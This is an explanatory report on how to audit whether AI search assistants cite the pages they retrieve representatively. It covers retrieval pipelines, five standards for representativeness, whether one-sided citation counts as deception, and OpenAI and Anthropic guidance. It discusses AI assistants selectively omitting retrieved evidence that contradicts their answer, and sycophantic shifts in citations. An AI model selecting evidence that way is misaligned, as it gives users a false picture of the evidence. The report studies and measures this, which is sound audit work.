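# Auditing whether AI assistants choose evidence representatively from what they retrieve

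## How an AI assistant gets from search results to citations

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok can search the web while answering a question, and they usually link to pages that support their statements. The underlying technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds documents for the question and a language model then writes an answer with those documents as part of its input. The retrieved pool is all the documents the search step gives the model for one answer, after merging duplicates. The cited set is the documents from that pool that the answer links to, and it is usually much smaller.

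Checks on AI citations have mostly tested whether each linked page supports the sentence that cites it. An assistant could pass these checks even if it retrieved pages that disagree with one another and cited only those on one side. To find out whether the citations as a group fairly represent what the search found, an auditor has to compare the cited pages with all the retrieved pages, which requires some knowledge of how pages get from a search into an answer.

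### From the question to the search results

AI assistants from different providers search and answer in much the same order. Google's developer guide for Gemini lists five steps: the model receives a prompt, determines whether a search would improve the answer, writes and runs one or more queries, processes the results, and returns an answer with links. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude follows the same order and can run several rounds of searches in one request.

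Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurements of these steps in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They collected 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from their own accounts on ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from all four companies, so that differences between users would not affect the comparison.

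AI assistants sometimes answer without searching, which leaves no retrieved pool to audit. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the shared prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. The companies' built-in instructions about when to search explain some of this difference. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions from GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat, so the model seems to matter more than its instructions.

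When a model searches, it rewrites the question. Nearly 80% of the donated prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all the queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Most of the words in the first queries came from the user's prompt or from earlier in the conversation, and more and more of the words in later queries came from results already retrieved. The wording matters because a query about "job losses" from a policy will probably return different pages from a query about its "employment effects", and the user typically sees neither query.

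A search engine then returns a short list of links for each query, averaging from about 5 on DeepSeek to about 14 on ChatGPT. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but neither site appeared in Claude's results.

### From the results to the links

A search result often reaches the model as a title and a short extract (a snippet), and the model may or may not open the page. OpenAI documents searching, opening a page, and finding text within a page as separate actions. Developers can also adjust how much text from the results enters the model's context, which is the text it processes when generating an answer.

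Some models often answer without opening any of the pages their search returns. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about 225 facts that had changed after their training, such as who runs a company. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, opened no page in 53.6% of the episodes in which it used its own web search. In one episode, it ran a single search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. It linked to an outdated article on PayPal's own site. When the researchers gave Luna and six other model configurations identical lists of results, the share of episodes with no page opened ranged from 2.6% to 76.0%. Luna's share in that test was 9.9%, so the rate depends on the search tool as well as the model.

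In the controlled test, 6.4% of answers based only on search snippets were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. Reading the page appears to explain part of the difference. Of 50 outdated claims about athletes, one model, gemma-4-31b, endorsed 14 when it had to find the right page in the search results and none when the researchers put the page in its prompt. These were short factual lookups, and a model may well read more before it answers a contested question. If it doesn't, it is choosing among studies based on a line or two from each.

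Search results can be filtered further before the model reads any of them. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) introduced a version of the search tool in which Claude writes and runs code to filter the results, and only what the code keeps enters the context.

Last come the answer and its links. xAI's *Citations*, the guide to how Grok reports its sources, is explicit that the model decides when and where to include them. In the donated conversations, Amani and colleagues counted the following averages for answers that used a search:

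| Platform | Links returned per answer | Links cited per answer | Share of returned links that the answer cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% |

These rates can change when a company's models are used outside its consumer product. When the researchers used the companies' programming interfaces, Grok 4.3 cited 25.5% of its results and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited 39.7%. The comparison with the donated conversations is loose because the prompts and model versions differed, but the wide gap between Grok's two rates suggests that the consumer product's settings strongly affect how much it cites. A few of the cited links, at most about 5% on any platform, did not come from the search results. The models presumably produced these links from memory, so the cited set as defined here excludes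 them.

An answer can contain far more citation markers than cited documents. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), an experiment on how the presentation of documents affects citations, a GPT-5.4 agent had to search before answering each of 130 everyday queries. It ran 346 searches with five results each, which returned 1,490 distinct documents, a median of 12 per query. The answers had a median of 29 citation markers, but the markers pointed to only six distinct documents.

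### What the search leaves out and what the model leaves out

An answer may leave out a page because the search engine never returned it. The engine may not have indexed the page, may have ranked it too low, or may have received a query that did not match it. The model may also have retrieved the page but not cited it, whether or not it opened the page first. Choosing which retrieved pages to cite is the selection step, and the audits in this report examine only that step. If a search returns ten pages that all take the same view, a model that cites only that view has represented the retrieved pages accurately, and any fault lies in the search.

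The search engine's retrieval and the model's selection are harder to separate in practice than in theory. The model writes the queries, so it influences what the engine returns. The filtering code that Claude writes is even harder to classify. The engine returned the pages that this code discards, but they never entered the context from which the model composed its answer. An auditor who counts those pages as part of the pool will get a different result from one who does not. Limits on how much text the search tool passes along are a separate case, because the provider or the developer sets them.

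An outside observer often can't tell whether an AI assistant failed to retrieve a page or retrieved it and didn't cite it. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through six AI search engines and found that the engines cited 4.3 pages per response on average, compared with 10.3 links returned by Google and Bing. But they deliberately recorded only the links that users see, so their data can't show which of the two happened when the AI engines rarely cited a website.

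Auditing how an assistant chooses its citations requires a record of the pages it retrieved, and providers differ in how much of that record they disclose. OpenAI offers developers a "sources" field, which it describes as the complete list of URLs the model consulted, and notes that it is often longer than the list of citations. xAI also returns every URL the agent encountered. The sample response in Google's guide includes the queries and the cited links but doesn't list the other pages retrieved. Even a list that looks complete may omit pages. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the "attribution gap" between the relevant pages a system visits and those it cites, and they suspected that OpenAI's logs at the time disclosed only some of the pages visited.

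### Correct, complete and misleading

Most citation checks use two measures. Citation correctness is the share of links whose page supports the sentence containing the link. Citation completeness is the share of claims needing a source that have one, and stricter versions count only claims that the source fully supports. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced systematic auditing of AI search engines with these measures, which it calls citation precision and citation recall. Human annotators examined four commercial systems and found that 74.5% of citations supported their sentence and only 51.5% of sentences had full support.

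Both measures start with the answer's text and then follow its links to the cited pages, so they exclude pages that the search returned but the answer left out. An invented example, which later sections reuse, shows the consequence.

Someone asks an assistant whether a certain policy reduces employment. The assistant's search retrieves 20 distinct pages, of which 12 conclude that the policy does and 8 that it does not. The search engine's top ten results include 9 pages from the first group and 1 from the second. Only 6 of the 20 pages report well-designed studies, three on each side. The assistant cites five pages, all of which conclude that the policy reduces employment, and each one supports the sentence that links to it.

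| Pages | Policy reduces employment | Policy does not reduce employment |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 retrieved | 12 | 8 |
| Top ten in the ranking | 9 | 1 |
| Well-designed studies | 3 | 3 |
| Cited in the answer | 5 | 0 |

Suppose that the answer makes five true claims, each with its own link, and scores five out of five on both correctness and completeness. A reader who clicked on every link would find nothing wrong, but would still come away thinking that the evidence points one way, when 8 of the 20 pages in the assistant's search results disagree.

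A short answer has to leave out most pages, and the majority did support a yes. How far this excuses the assistant depends on whether its five links should resemble all 20 pages, the top ten or the six good studies. Measuring correctness and completeness cannot settle which comparison is right.

Later audits went beyond checking an answer's links. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which comes closest to catching the problem in the employment example, put 303 questions to nine AI search and research tools. It counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided if the answer lacked either statements in favour or statements against. Among the tools' slower "deep research" modes, the share of one-sided answers ran from 54.7% for GPT-5 to 94.8% for Microsoft's Copilot. The employment answer would fail this test, but so would an identical answer from an assistant whose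 20 retrieved pages all said yes, because the test does not use the retrieved pages. A single dissenting sentence would also have been enough for the employment answer to pass.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured what they call citation thoroughness. Of all the cases in which one of the tool's listed sources supports a statement in the answer, they computed the share in which the answer cites that source. If all 20 pages in the example are listed, leaving out the seven uncited pages that say yes would probably lower the score, since they are likely to support some of the answer's sentences. Leaving out the eight that say no does not lower it, because they support none of those sentences. The assistant could therefore raise its score by adding more links to the side it already favours.

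Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 pairs of a sentence and a page it cited, from ten models. They judged that 27.1% of the citations came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. Differences between providers explained 88–96% of the variation in citation quality, and the researchers attribute this largely to the providers' search systems. That may be right, but models from one provider have much in common besides a search system, and a dataset of cited pages alone cannot show whether the search also returned better ones.

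The same gap affects comparisons between products. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 queries to several systems and looked at which sources each one cited and how heavily its summary drew on them. Social media made up 0.1% of the citations from GPT-4o-mini with web search, compared with 13.4% of the links in ordinary Google results. The model may have avoided such pages, or its search tool may have returned hardly any.

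Among these studies, Amani and colleagues did compare the cited links with the returned ones, using Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity. They found that the cited links came from higher-ranked sites than the search results as a whole. They interpreted this as a preference for more authoritative sources, though Tranco measures popularity rather than reliability. They did not compare the pages' conclusions, which is the comparison needed for the employment example.

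## What it means for citations to be representative

Whether the assistant in the employment example chose its five links fairly depends on what "representative" means. In three 1979 papers, all titled *Representative Sampling*, William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified nine uses of the word across non-scientific writing, science outside statistics, and statistics itself. Some writers called their data representative merely to praise it. Others meant that nothing had biased the choice of cases, that the sample was a miniature of the population, that it contained typical cases, or that it covered the population's variety. Some used the word as a vague term that they then made precise. Statisticians also used it for a particular sampling method, for samples that allow good estimates, and for samples good enough for the purpose at hand.

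These meanings can conflict. A 1,000-person miniature of a country with 50 million voters would probably contain nobody from a community of 5,000, but a sample meant to cover the country's variety would have to include someone from it. How someone chose a sample also differs from what the sample looks like, since a fair lottery sometimes produces a lopsided sample and a biased chooser can produce a balanced one by accident. The five standards below concern only what the cited set looks like.

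### Five standards for the same 20 pages

Each standard compares the cited set with the retrieved pool on an attribute, such as stance, publisher or language. In the employment example, the attribute is the page's conclusion. The 12 retrieved pages that conclude the policy reduces employment are "yes" pages, and the other 8 are "no" pages.

| Standard | Definition | Five links that would meet it |
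|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Each position's share of the cited pages equals its share of the pool | 3 yes, 2 no |
| Weighted | Each position's share of the cited pages equals its share of the pool's total weight, where the auditor has declared beforehand how to weight pages for relevance and quality | If only well-designed studies have weight: 3 yes and 2 no, or 2 yes and 3 no |
| Coverage | Each distinct position in the pool has at least one cited page | Any mix with at least one page of each kind |
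| Equal | Each position has the same number of cited pages | None exactly; 3 to 2 either way is closest |
| Same-conclusion | A reader of the cited pages would conclude what a reader of the whole pool would conclude | Depends on how the reader weighs the pages |

The assistant cited five yes pages and no others, which fails the proportional, coverage and equal standards. Yes pages make up 60% of the pool and 100% of the citations. The difference of 40 percentage points is the selection shift, which is the cited set's score on an attribute minus the pool's score.

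Under the weighted standard, the target share for yes pages is their total weight divided by the total weight of all the pages, so the verdict depends on the weights. Suppose a well-designed study counts three times as much as any other page. The three well-designed yes studies and nine other yes pages then have a total weight of 18, and the three well-designed no studies and five other no pages have a total weight of 14. The target is 18/32, or 56%. For five links, that again means three yes and two no.

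But an auditor could instead give weight only to the search engine's top ten results, nine of which support a yes answer. The target would then be 4.5 yes links out of five, so the assistant's five would be as close as four. Someone who chose the weights after seeing the citations could reach almost any verdict, so the definition requires the auditor to declare the weights first. Quality ratings carry a similar risk, because people tend to find fault with studies whose conclusions they dislike. Raters could avoid some of this bias by scoring each study's methods without seeing its findings.

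The coverage standard depends on how finely the auditor divides the positions. If two of the eight "no" pages conclude that the policy *raises* employment, there are arguably three positions. Splitting the pages further by age group, region and time period could easily produce more positions than the answer has links.

The same-conclusion standard seems closest to what readers care about, but the auditor has to assume how a reader weighs evidence. One simple assumption is that the reader treats each page as an independent test that is twice as likely to be right as wrong. Starting from even odds, this reader doubles the odds of "yes" for each yes page and halves them for each no page. All 20 pages together give odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance that the policy reduces employment. The five cited pages give 32 to 1, or 97%. Three yes pages and two no pages, which would meet the proportional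 standard exactly, give only 2 to 1, or 67%.

So the one-sided citations bring this reader much closer than the proportional ones do to the conclusion they would draw from the whole pool. The strength of the evidence depends on how many more yes pages than no pages there are, and that difference is smaller in a small sample with the same proportions as the pool.

Assuming independence favors the assistant, since web pages often repeat one another. A reader who trusts only well-designed studies would end at even odds after reading the whole pool, because those studies split three to three. If the assistant's five links included all three of the well-designed yes studies, the same reader would end at 8 to 1 in favor of yes. Whether the five links pass the same-conclusion standard therefore depends on which reader the auditor has in mind.

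### Where each standard fails

The employment example is easier in some ways than other pools, because both sides have plenty of pages and some good studies.

Suppose a search returns one strong meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies and finds no effect, and 19 weak articles claiming there is one. The assistant has room for five links. The proportional standard fails badly here because it would leave out the meta-analysis, which makes up 5% of the pool, so its share is a quarter of a link, which rounds to zero. The coverage standard would include the meta-analysis but allow four weak articles beside it. The equal standard would pair the meta-analysis with a single weak article, as if the two deserved the same trust.

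The weighted standard does better but is still hard to meet. If the auditor gives the meta-analysis three times the weight of all the weak articles combined, its side should have three quarters of the links, but that side has only one page. Link counts cannot show that one page deserves most of the reader's attention, so the assistant has to explain this in the text of its answer. Only the same-conclusion standard handles the case easily. Under that standard, the assistant could cite the meta-analysis alone, or cite it with one weak article and explain why the two differ in value.

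Different failures occur when nearly all the sources agree. If 18 good pages agree and 2 dissent, the equal standard would give the 2 dissenting pages as much space as the other 18. This is called false balance, because the two sides get equal space even though the evidence for them is very unequal.

In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff compared newspaper coverage of global warming with the state of the science, rather than with what each reporter had found. They coded 636 articles that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution, which was much closer to the scientific consensus. A reporter who phoned one climate scientist and one sceptic,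 then quoted both at equal length, would have represented the calls accurately but still misrepresented the science. An assistant can likewise misrepresent the evidence on a question by citing representatively from an unrepresentative set of search results.

The coverage standard produces a milder version of false balance. It gives the dissenters one link in five, so 10% of the pages get 20% of the citations, and the distortion grows as the dissenting group gets smaller. The proportional standard works reasonably well, but it allots the dissenters half a link, which doesn't determine whether a given answer should cite them. The same-conclusion standard would let the assistant leave them out, unless the auditor counts the amount of disagreement as part of the conclusion. If they are left out, the reader would get the right verdict but might believe that nobody disagrees.

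A user may also ask for one side's best arguments, perhaps to prepare for a debate. An auditor who compares the citations with the whole pool under the proportional, coverage, equal or same-conclusion standard would wrongly fault the assistant for doing what the user asked. The weighted standard can still work if its relevance weights follow the request. Pages that answer "no" then get a weight of zero, and the auditor checks whether the assistant picked the strongest of the 12 pages that answer "yes". One-sided citation does no harm here because the user asked for it and so knows about the filter.

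The last case is an answer with room for only one citation. In the employment example, citing either a yes page or a no page would be far from the 60:40 split. An assistant could meet the proportional standard over many answers by citing a yes page 60% of the time, but each user would still see only one side. The weighted standard has the same problem, and the coverage and equal standards can't be met unless the cited page sets out both positions. A good review article might do that, and it could also meet the same-conclusion standard. Auditors therefore need a category for pages that report mixed evidence, or they will count a link to a balanced review as a link to one side.

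No standard works in all four cases. The weighted standard seems the best basis for an audit because it can account for study quality and what the user asked for, and it produces a number others can check. From here on, a cited set is representative if it matches the retrieved pool on a named attribute, after applying any relevance and quality weights the auditor declared beforehand. The proportional standard is the special case where all pages have equal weight. When very few pages have most of the weight, or the answer has only one or two links, the number will mean little, and an auditor should look at what a reader would conclude.

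### Whether one-sided citation is deceptive

An unrepresentative set of citations might only be a flaw in the answer, like poor organisation, or it could be a form of deception. The argument that it is deceptive assumes that readers take the citations as a guide to the evidence the assistant found, that they cannot see everything it retrieved, and that the selection changes what they believe. If all three are true, one-sided citations give readers a false picture of the evidence that they cannot easily detect.

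People who regard citations as receipts would deny that readers take them as a guide to anything. On this view, a link shows where a claim came from, not what else the assistant retrieved. If the assistant makes five true claims and links each one to a page that supports it, they would ask nothing more of its citations.

This view is sensible for many answers. When someone asks who runs a company, one link to a current page is enough, and nobody would mistake it for a survey of opinion. The view is much less convincing when a user asks whether a policy reduces employment and can see that the assistant has searched. Similarly, if a doctor looks into a treatment and reports five favourable studies, the patient will assume that the doctor did not also find eight unfavourable ones.

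Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to links without using them as receipts for individual claims. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when citations were present, even if the citations were random, and trusted them less after checking the links. This doesn't establish that readers draw conclusions from the mix of sources, which the argument needs. But even if links only support individual claims, the text still has to tell the reader that 8 of the 20 pages disagree, and the employment answer is misleading because it leaves this out.

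Some readers can see which pages are in the pool. OpenAI, for example, gives developers a list of the pages its models consulted, and a developer could display it. But a list of 20 titles doesn't show what the pages conclude. Users can also run their own searches, but if they don't know the assistant's queries, they will probably retrieve different pages.

A subtler objection, from economics, is that readers can work out what is missing without seeing it. In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom modelled a salesman who knows how good his product is and can withhold information but cannot lie. In an example with invented numbers, quality runs from 1 to 10, and buyers pay according to the average quality they expect. If every salesman kept quiet, buyers would expect 5.5, so anyone selling a product rated 6 or higher would do better to reveal it. Buyers would then expect the silent salesmen's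 products to average 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 would speak up too. This continues until only salesmen with the worst product stay silent, so buyers treat silence as bad news and salesmen gain nothing from it.

Milgrom's buyers suspect the salesman of hiding information because they know that he wants to make a sale and that he has the information he isn't sharing. Readers who see five yes links in the employment answer have less reason to suspect that the assistant is hiding no pages, because it has no obvious stake in the policy and they don't know whether its search found any. Distrusting every one-sided set of links would not help, because sometimes the evidence really is one-sided.

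An assistant's selection of sources can change how confident readers are without changing which side they favour, and the right level of confidence depends on how the assistant chose those sources. Most of the retrieved pages supported "yes", so readers would arguably have reached the same answer anyway. Many readers also never look at the links, which may limit the selection's effect on their beliefs.

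Eliezer Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) gives an example in which the same true report supports opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. A coin is biased two to one, with equal chances that it favours heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had planned to report those three flips whatever happened, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails.

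Similarly, if the assistant picks its five links without regard to the pages' conclusions, five yes pages are decent evidence that the pool leans towards yes. If it cites only yes pages, the links show only that the search found at least five of them, which would also be true of a pool with 5 yes pages and 15 no pages. Readers who assume the first rule when the assistant follows the second will be too confident. Researchers could study how much this affects real people by giving some participants the cited pages and others the whole pool.

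Even if all three premises are granted, "deception" may be too strong a word, because it usually implies intent. The October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, likewise defines lying by omission as "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth" (OpenAI, 2025). The eight no pages would materially change a user's understanding, but five yes links are not proof that the model withheld them deliberately. It may have cited the first pages in the search results, most of which happened to be yes pages.

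Unrepresentative citation can therefore mislead people, at least when an answer is presented as a summary of the evidence. Calling it deception requires more than a single answer can provide, such as evidence that the assistant would have cited the same pages if fewer of them, or none, had reached the opposite conclusion.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Parts of both companies' published guidance apply whether or not the question of intent is settled. OpenAI's Model Spec addresses selection in several places besides its definition of lying. The October 2025 edition forbids models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". On topics with multiple perspectives, the model should fairly describe the significant views, especially those with support from reliable sources. It should make the best case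 for each and divide its attention among them "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

Despite the word "proportionately", this is closest to the weighted standard, with acceptance and evidence as the weights. OpenAI doesn't give a general rule for when the two conflict, as they would for a popular belief with little evidence, but for factual questions the Spec tells the model to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. It also asks for the best arguments for each significant view, which adds an element of coverage. The Spec rejects "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing perspective, which rules out the equal standard as a general policy.

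These instructions concern the evidence in the world, whereas a selection audit compares citations with the evidence in the pool, which can be different. If a search returns 15 poor articles denying a well-established finding and 5 good ones supporting it, a model that follows the Spec should cite mostly the good ones. An auditor using the proportional standard would record a large selection shift and might mistake it for bias. An auditor who sensibly weighted the articles by quality would record a much smaller shift.

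The Spec's passage on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is easier to test. It says the factual parts of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question. An auditor could give the model the same retrieved pages twice, once with a neutral question and once with a question that reveals the user's opinion, and compare the links in the two answers.

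Objectivity is only a default, however. Users can ask for an argument from any point on the spectrum of opinion, and developers can build an assistant that always takes one side. The Spec gives the example of a developer who instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. Unlike in the debate-preparation case, the reader did not request this filter, and the Spec acknowledges that they may not know about it. OpenAI is stricter about products such as ChatGPT, where it says that third-party customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

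OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026, organising its guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company dropped most of its detailed style guidance but kept objectivity as one of the stronger defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. Someone who asks "Why does this policy destroy jobs?" has revealed an opinion without requesting a one-sided answer, so the default should presumably still apply. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) also reports that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise be objective.

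The revision does not appear to have changed OpenAI's general approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, though he noted many reworded passages. The 2025 wording is therefore probably still a good guide to what the company wants, but an auditor who checks a current model against a particular sentence should quote it from the current edition.

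*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Its honesty standard rules out intentionally creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. Five accurate links to one side of a debate could create such an impression. Claude is also meant to offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions, but to avoid false balance.

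Anthropic rejects the equal standard where the evidence is lopsided and wants something like the same-conclusion standard, since it doesn't want readers to come away with a false picture. It gives no formula for dividing attention among positions, so an auditor would have to supply the weights, and Anthropic could dispute them. OpenAI does name acceptance and evidential support as factors, but it doesn't specify how to measure either.

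Models also don't always follow published standards. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models against the Spec and reported compliance rates in the mid-to-high 80s for the later GPT-5 models. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how they should behave and found inconsistencies of up to 20%. These figures cover many kinds of behaviour, so they can't show how often models select evidence unfairly. *SpecEval* also uses language models to judge the responses, and a judge that is given only the response cannot tell which pages the response left out.

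## Which retrieved evidence the citations should be compared with

The selection shift compares the cited pages with the retrieved ones, so its size depends on which pages an auditor counts as retrieved. The auditor could count every result the search tool listed, every page the model opened, every passage that entered the model's context, or only the passages relevant to the question.

### Four ways to count the pool

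This choice can change the verdict on a single answer. In the employment example, suppose the search tool gave the assistant a short extract from each of the 20 pages. The assistant then opened the five yes pages it later cited and one no page, which added 16 passages to its context, 15 of them from the yes pages. Two thirds of all the text from yes pages is about wages or prices rather than jobs.

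| What the auditor counts | Yes | No | Yes share | Selection shift of five yes links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every result listed | 12 pages | 8 pages | 60% | 40 points |
| Every page opened | 5 pages | 1 page | 83% | 17 points |
| Every passage in context | 27 passages | 9 passages | 75% | 25 points |
| Relevant passages only | 9 passages | 9 passages | 50% | 50 points |

Comparing citations only with opened pages is the most lenient option, because the model has already chosen which pages to open. If the assistant had opened only the five pages it cited, the shift would be zero, and the audit would miss that earlier selection. The pool of opened pages can also be empty, as it was in more than half of GPT-5.6 Luna's search episodes in the study by Walters and colleagues.

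Retrieved passages come closest to what the model processed, but counting each one separately gives long pages more weight than short ones. Extracts from cited and uncited pages also differ in length. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser as it answers. They put 80 questions to the Instant versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, 20 times each. About 17% of the extracts from cited pages had at least 500 characters, compared with under 2% of those from uncited pages. Longer extracts may give the model more to cite, or the search tool may return more text from the pages that fit the question best.

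In either case, the text the model received may not include an uncited page's conclusion. An auditor could therefore record each page's stance twice, once from that text and once from the full page. If the eight pages that answer "no" look neutral in their extracts, the assistant failed to read the opposing evidence, which is a different fault from reading it and not citing it.

Restricting the pool to relevant passages removes pages that no sensible answer would cite, but someone has to judge relevance. Keeping every document in the pool and expressing relevance through the weights declared beforehand is safer, because anyone can then recompute the result with different weights. The main comparison should therefore use every document the search step showed the model, whether as an extract or in full. The pages the model opened are worth reporting too, because they help show at which stage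 one side's evidence was lost.

An audit also needs to define which pages count as cited. ChatGPT sometimes attaches supporting pages to a main reference, and Jiang and colleagues count a supporting page as cited whenever the model selects its main reference, even if users see no separate link to it. That makes sense for studying how ChatGPT assembles its references. An audit of what readers see should count only the displayed links, because a dissenting page without one doesn't make the list readers see any less one-sided.

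### Copies, and articles that rest on one study

A pool can look more one-sided than it is when it contains the same material several times. The simplest duplicates are pages listed under two addresses, which auditors can merge by removing tracking codes and other parts that don't affect the content. Copies on different websites are harder to catch. News agencies license their stories to many outlets, and some sites copy articles. Altiorem's *AI search has a citation problem* summarises a test in which researchers gave AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. The tools often cited a syndicated or copied version instead of the original.

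Suppose the employment search had listed 26 results because seven websites carried the same agency story, which concludes that the policy reduces employment. Without merging, 18 of the 26 results, or 69%, are yes pages. Merging the seven copies into one leaves the original 20 pages, 60% of which are yes pages. The auditor must apply the same rule to the citations. Otherwise, an assistant that sensibly linked to one copy would appear to have left out six yes pages.

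Auditors should merge copies of a story when the attribute is stance or study quality, so that seven copies count as one document. They should keep the copies separate when the attribute is publisher, because the choice between the original and a copy on another site is part of what they want to measure.

Articles with different wording can still rest on the same evidence. Suppose that six of the 12 yes pages are news reports about a single working paper. The yes side then has seven independent sources and the no side has eight, so the majority is now no. The reader from the previous section, who treats each page as an independent test, would move from odds of 16 to 1 in favour of yes to odds of 2 to 1 against. If all five citations link to reports on the working paper, they give the reader only one piece of evidence.

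Treating the six reports as one source may go too far, since some reporters may have interviewed other economists or checked the data themselves. An auditor could record both the document and the study behind it, then calculate the shift once by document and once by study. If the two results support different verdicts, the auditor should say that the verdict depends on how much the news reports add to the study.

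### Whether the log lists everything

All of these comparisons need a complete search log. In their study of the attribution gap (*Data & Policy*, 2026), Strauss and colleagues analysed 13,929 answers from 11 search models, dating from March and April 2025 and taken from LMArena, a site where users compare models. When counting the visited pages that each answer did not cite, they discarded citations that did not match the log and treated every logged page as relevant, assuming that the provider had already filtered out irrelevant pages.

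For a typical question about current affairs, the researchers' statistical model predicted about three uncited pages for both Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar, but only 0.18 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o's figure was so low because OpenAI's logs left out most uncited pages, rather than because GPT-4o cited almost everything it read. They noted that 7% of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from its log, and that in limited testing OpenAI's own search interface displayed far more visits than the logs did.

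The missing 7% is weak evidence by itself, because a model can also produce a link from memory. The extra visits in the interface are stronger evidence, although the interface may search differently from the version that LMArena used. If the researchers are right that the logs list only cited pages, the logs are useless for auditing selection, because the pool is identical to the cited set and the selection shift is zero on every attribute, however biased the model's choices were.

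Even with complete logs, the attribution gap can't reveal bias because it only counts pages. An answer that leaves out three pages agreeing with it has the same gap as one that leaves out three pages contradicting it. Auditors also have nothing to compare when an answer has no citations, as was the case for 92% of Gemini's answers.

OpenAI's logs now seem fuller. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 90 days of answers to commercial questions, mostly about home internet in the United States. To see the searches behind such answers, they sent the 651 home-internet questions through OpenAI's and Google's programming interfaces (APIs), 13 times in all. The model they call ChatGPT was GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, using OpenAI's search tool.

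For ChatGPT, this replay returned the model's queries and a ranked list of pages for each search. The model consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three. All 22,315 cited URLs appeared in these lists. The lists also contained many uncited pages, so OpenAI had not trimmed them to the cited ones, though it could have omitted others.

Auditors can also use the ranked lists to calculate a page's chance of being cited. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked 6 to 10 and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. In the employment example, seven of the eight "no" pages rank below tenth. At these rates, those seven would together receive about a quarter of a citation on average. The assistant could therefore cite only one side by following its search ranking, regardless of what the pages conclude. The model may favour top results because they are better or because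 it reads them first. Experiments that change the order of the results can help separate these explanations.

Even among pages with the same rank, those on the internet providers' own websites had 1.7 times the odds of being cited, while Reddit threads had 0.3 times the odds. Chen and Koudas thus found a preference for certain kinds of publisher in the selection step itself. They could not have separated this preference from the effects of the search without the uncited pages.

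### A faithful sample of a skewed pool

An assistant can represent a skewed pool accurately and still mislead the reader. An audit of selection will not detect this because it does not cover the search. When Jiang and colleagues asked questions in Chinese, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 searched only in English in about two thirds of the runs. If those searches returned mostly English pages, an assistant that cited mostly English pages would have a selection shift near zero on language, even if good Chinese sources existed. Search results can also be concentrated on a few websites. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, ten websites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's search results and 32% of Grok's.

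The search can also affect citations more than the content of the pages does. Chen and Koudas studied why ChatGPT cited some pages more often than others on the same website over the 90 days. Fourteen page features, including length, headings and how well the text matched the questions, explained 2.8% of the variation. How often the replay retrieved a page and how often it ranked the page in the top five explained 32% (95% confidence interval 24% to 42%). When the researchers shuffled these retrieval measures among pages of the same website, the measures explained 0.05%.

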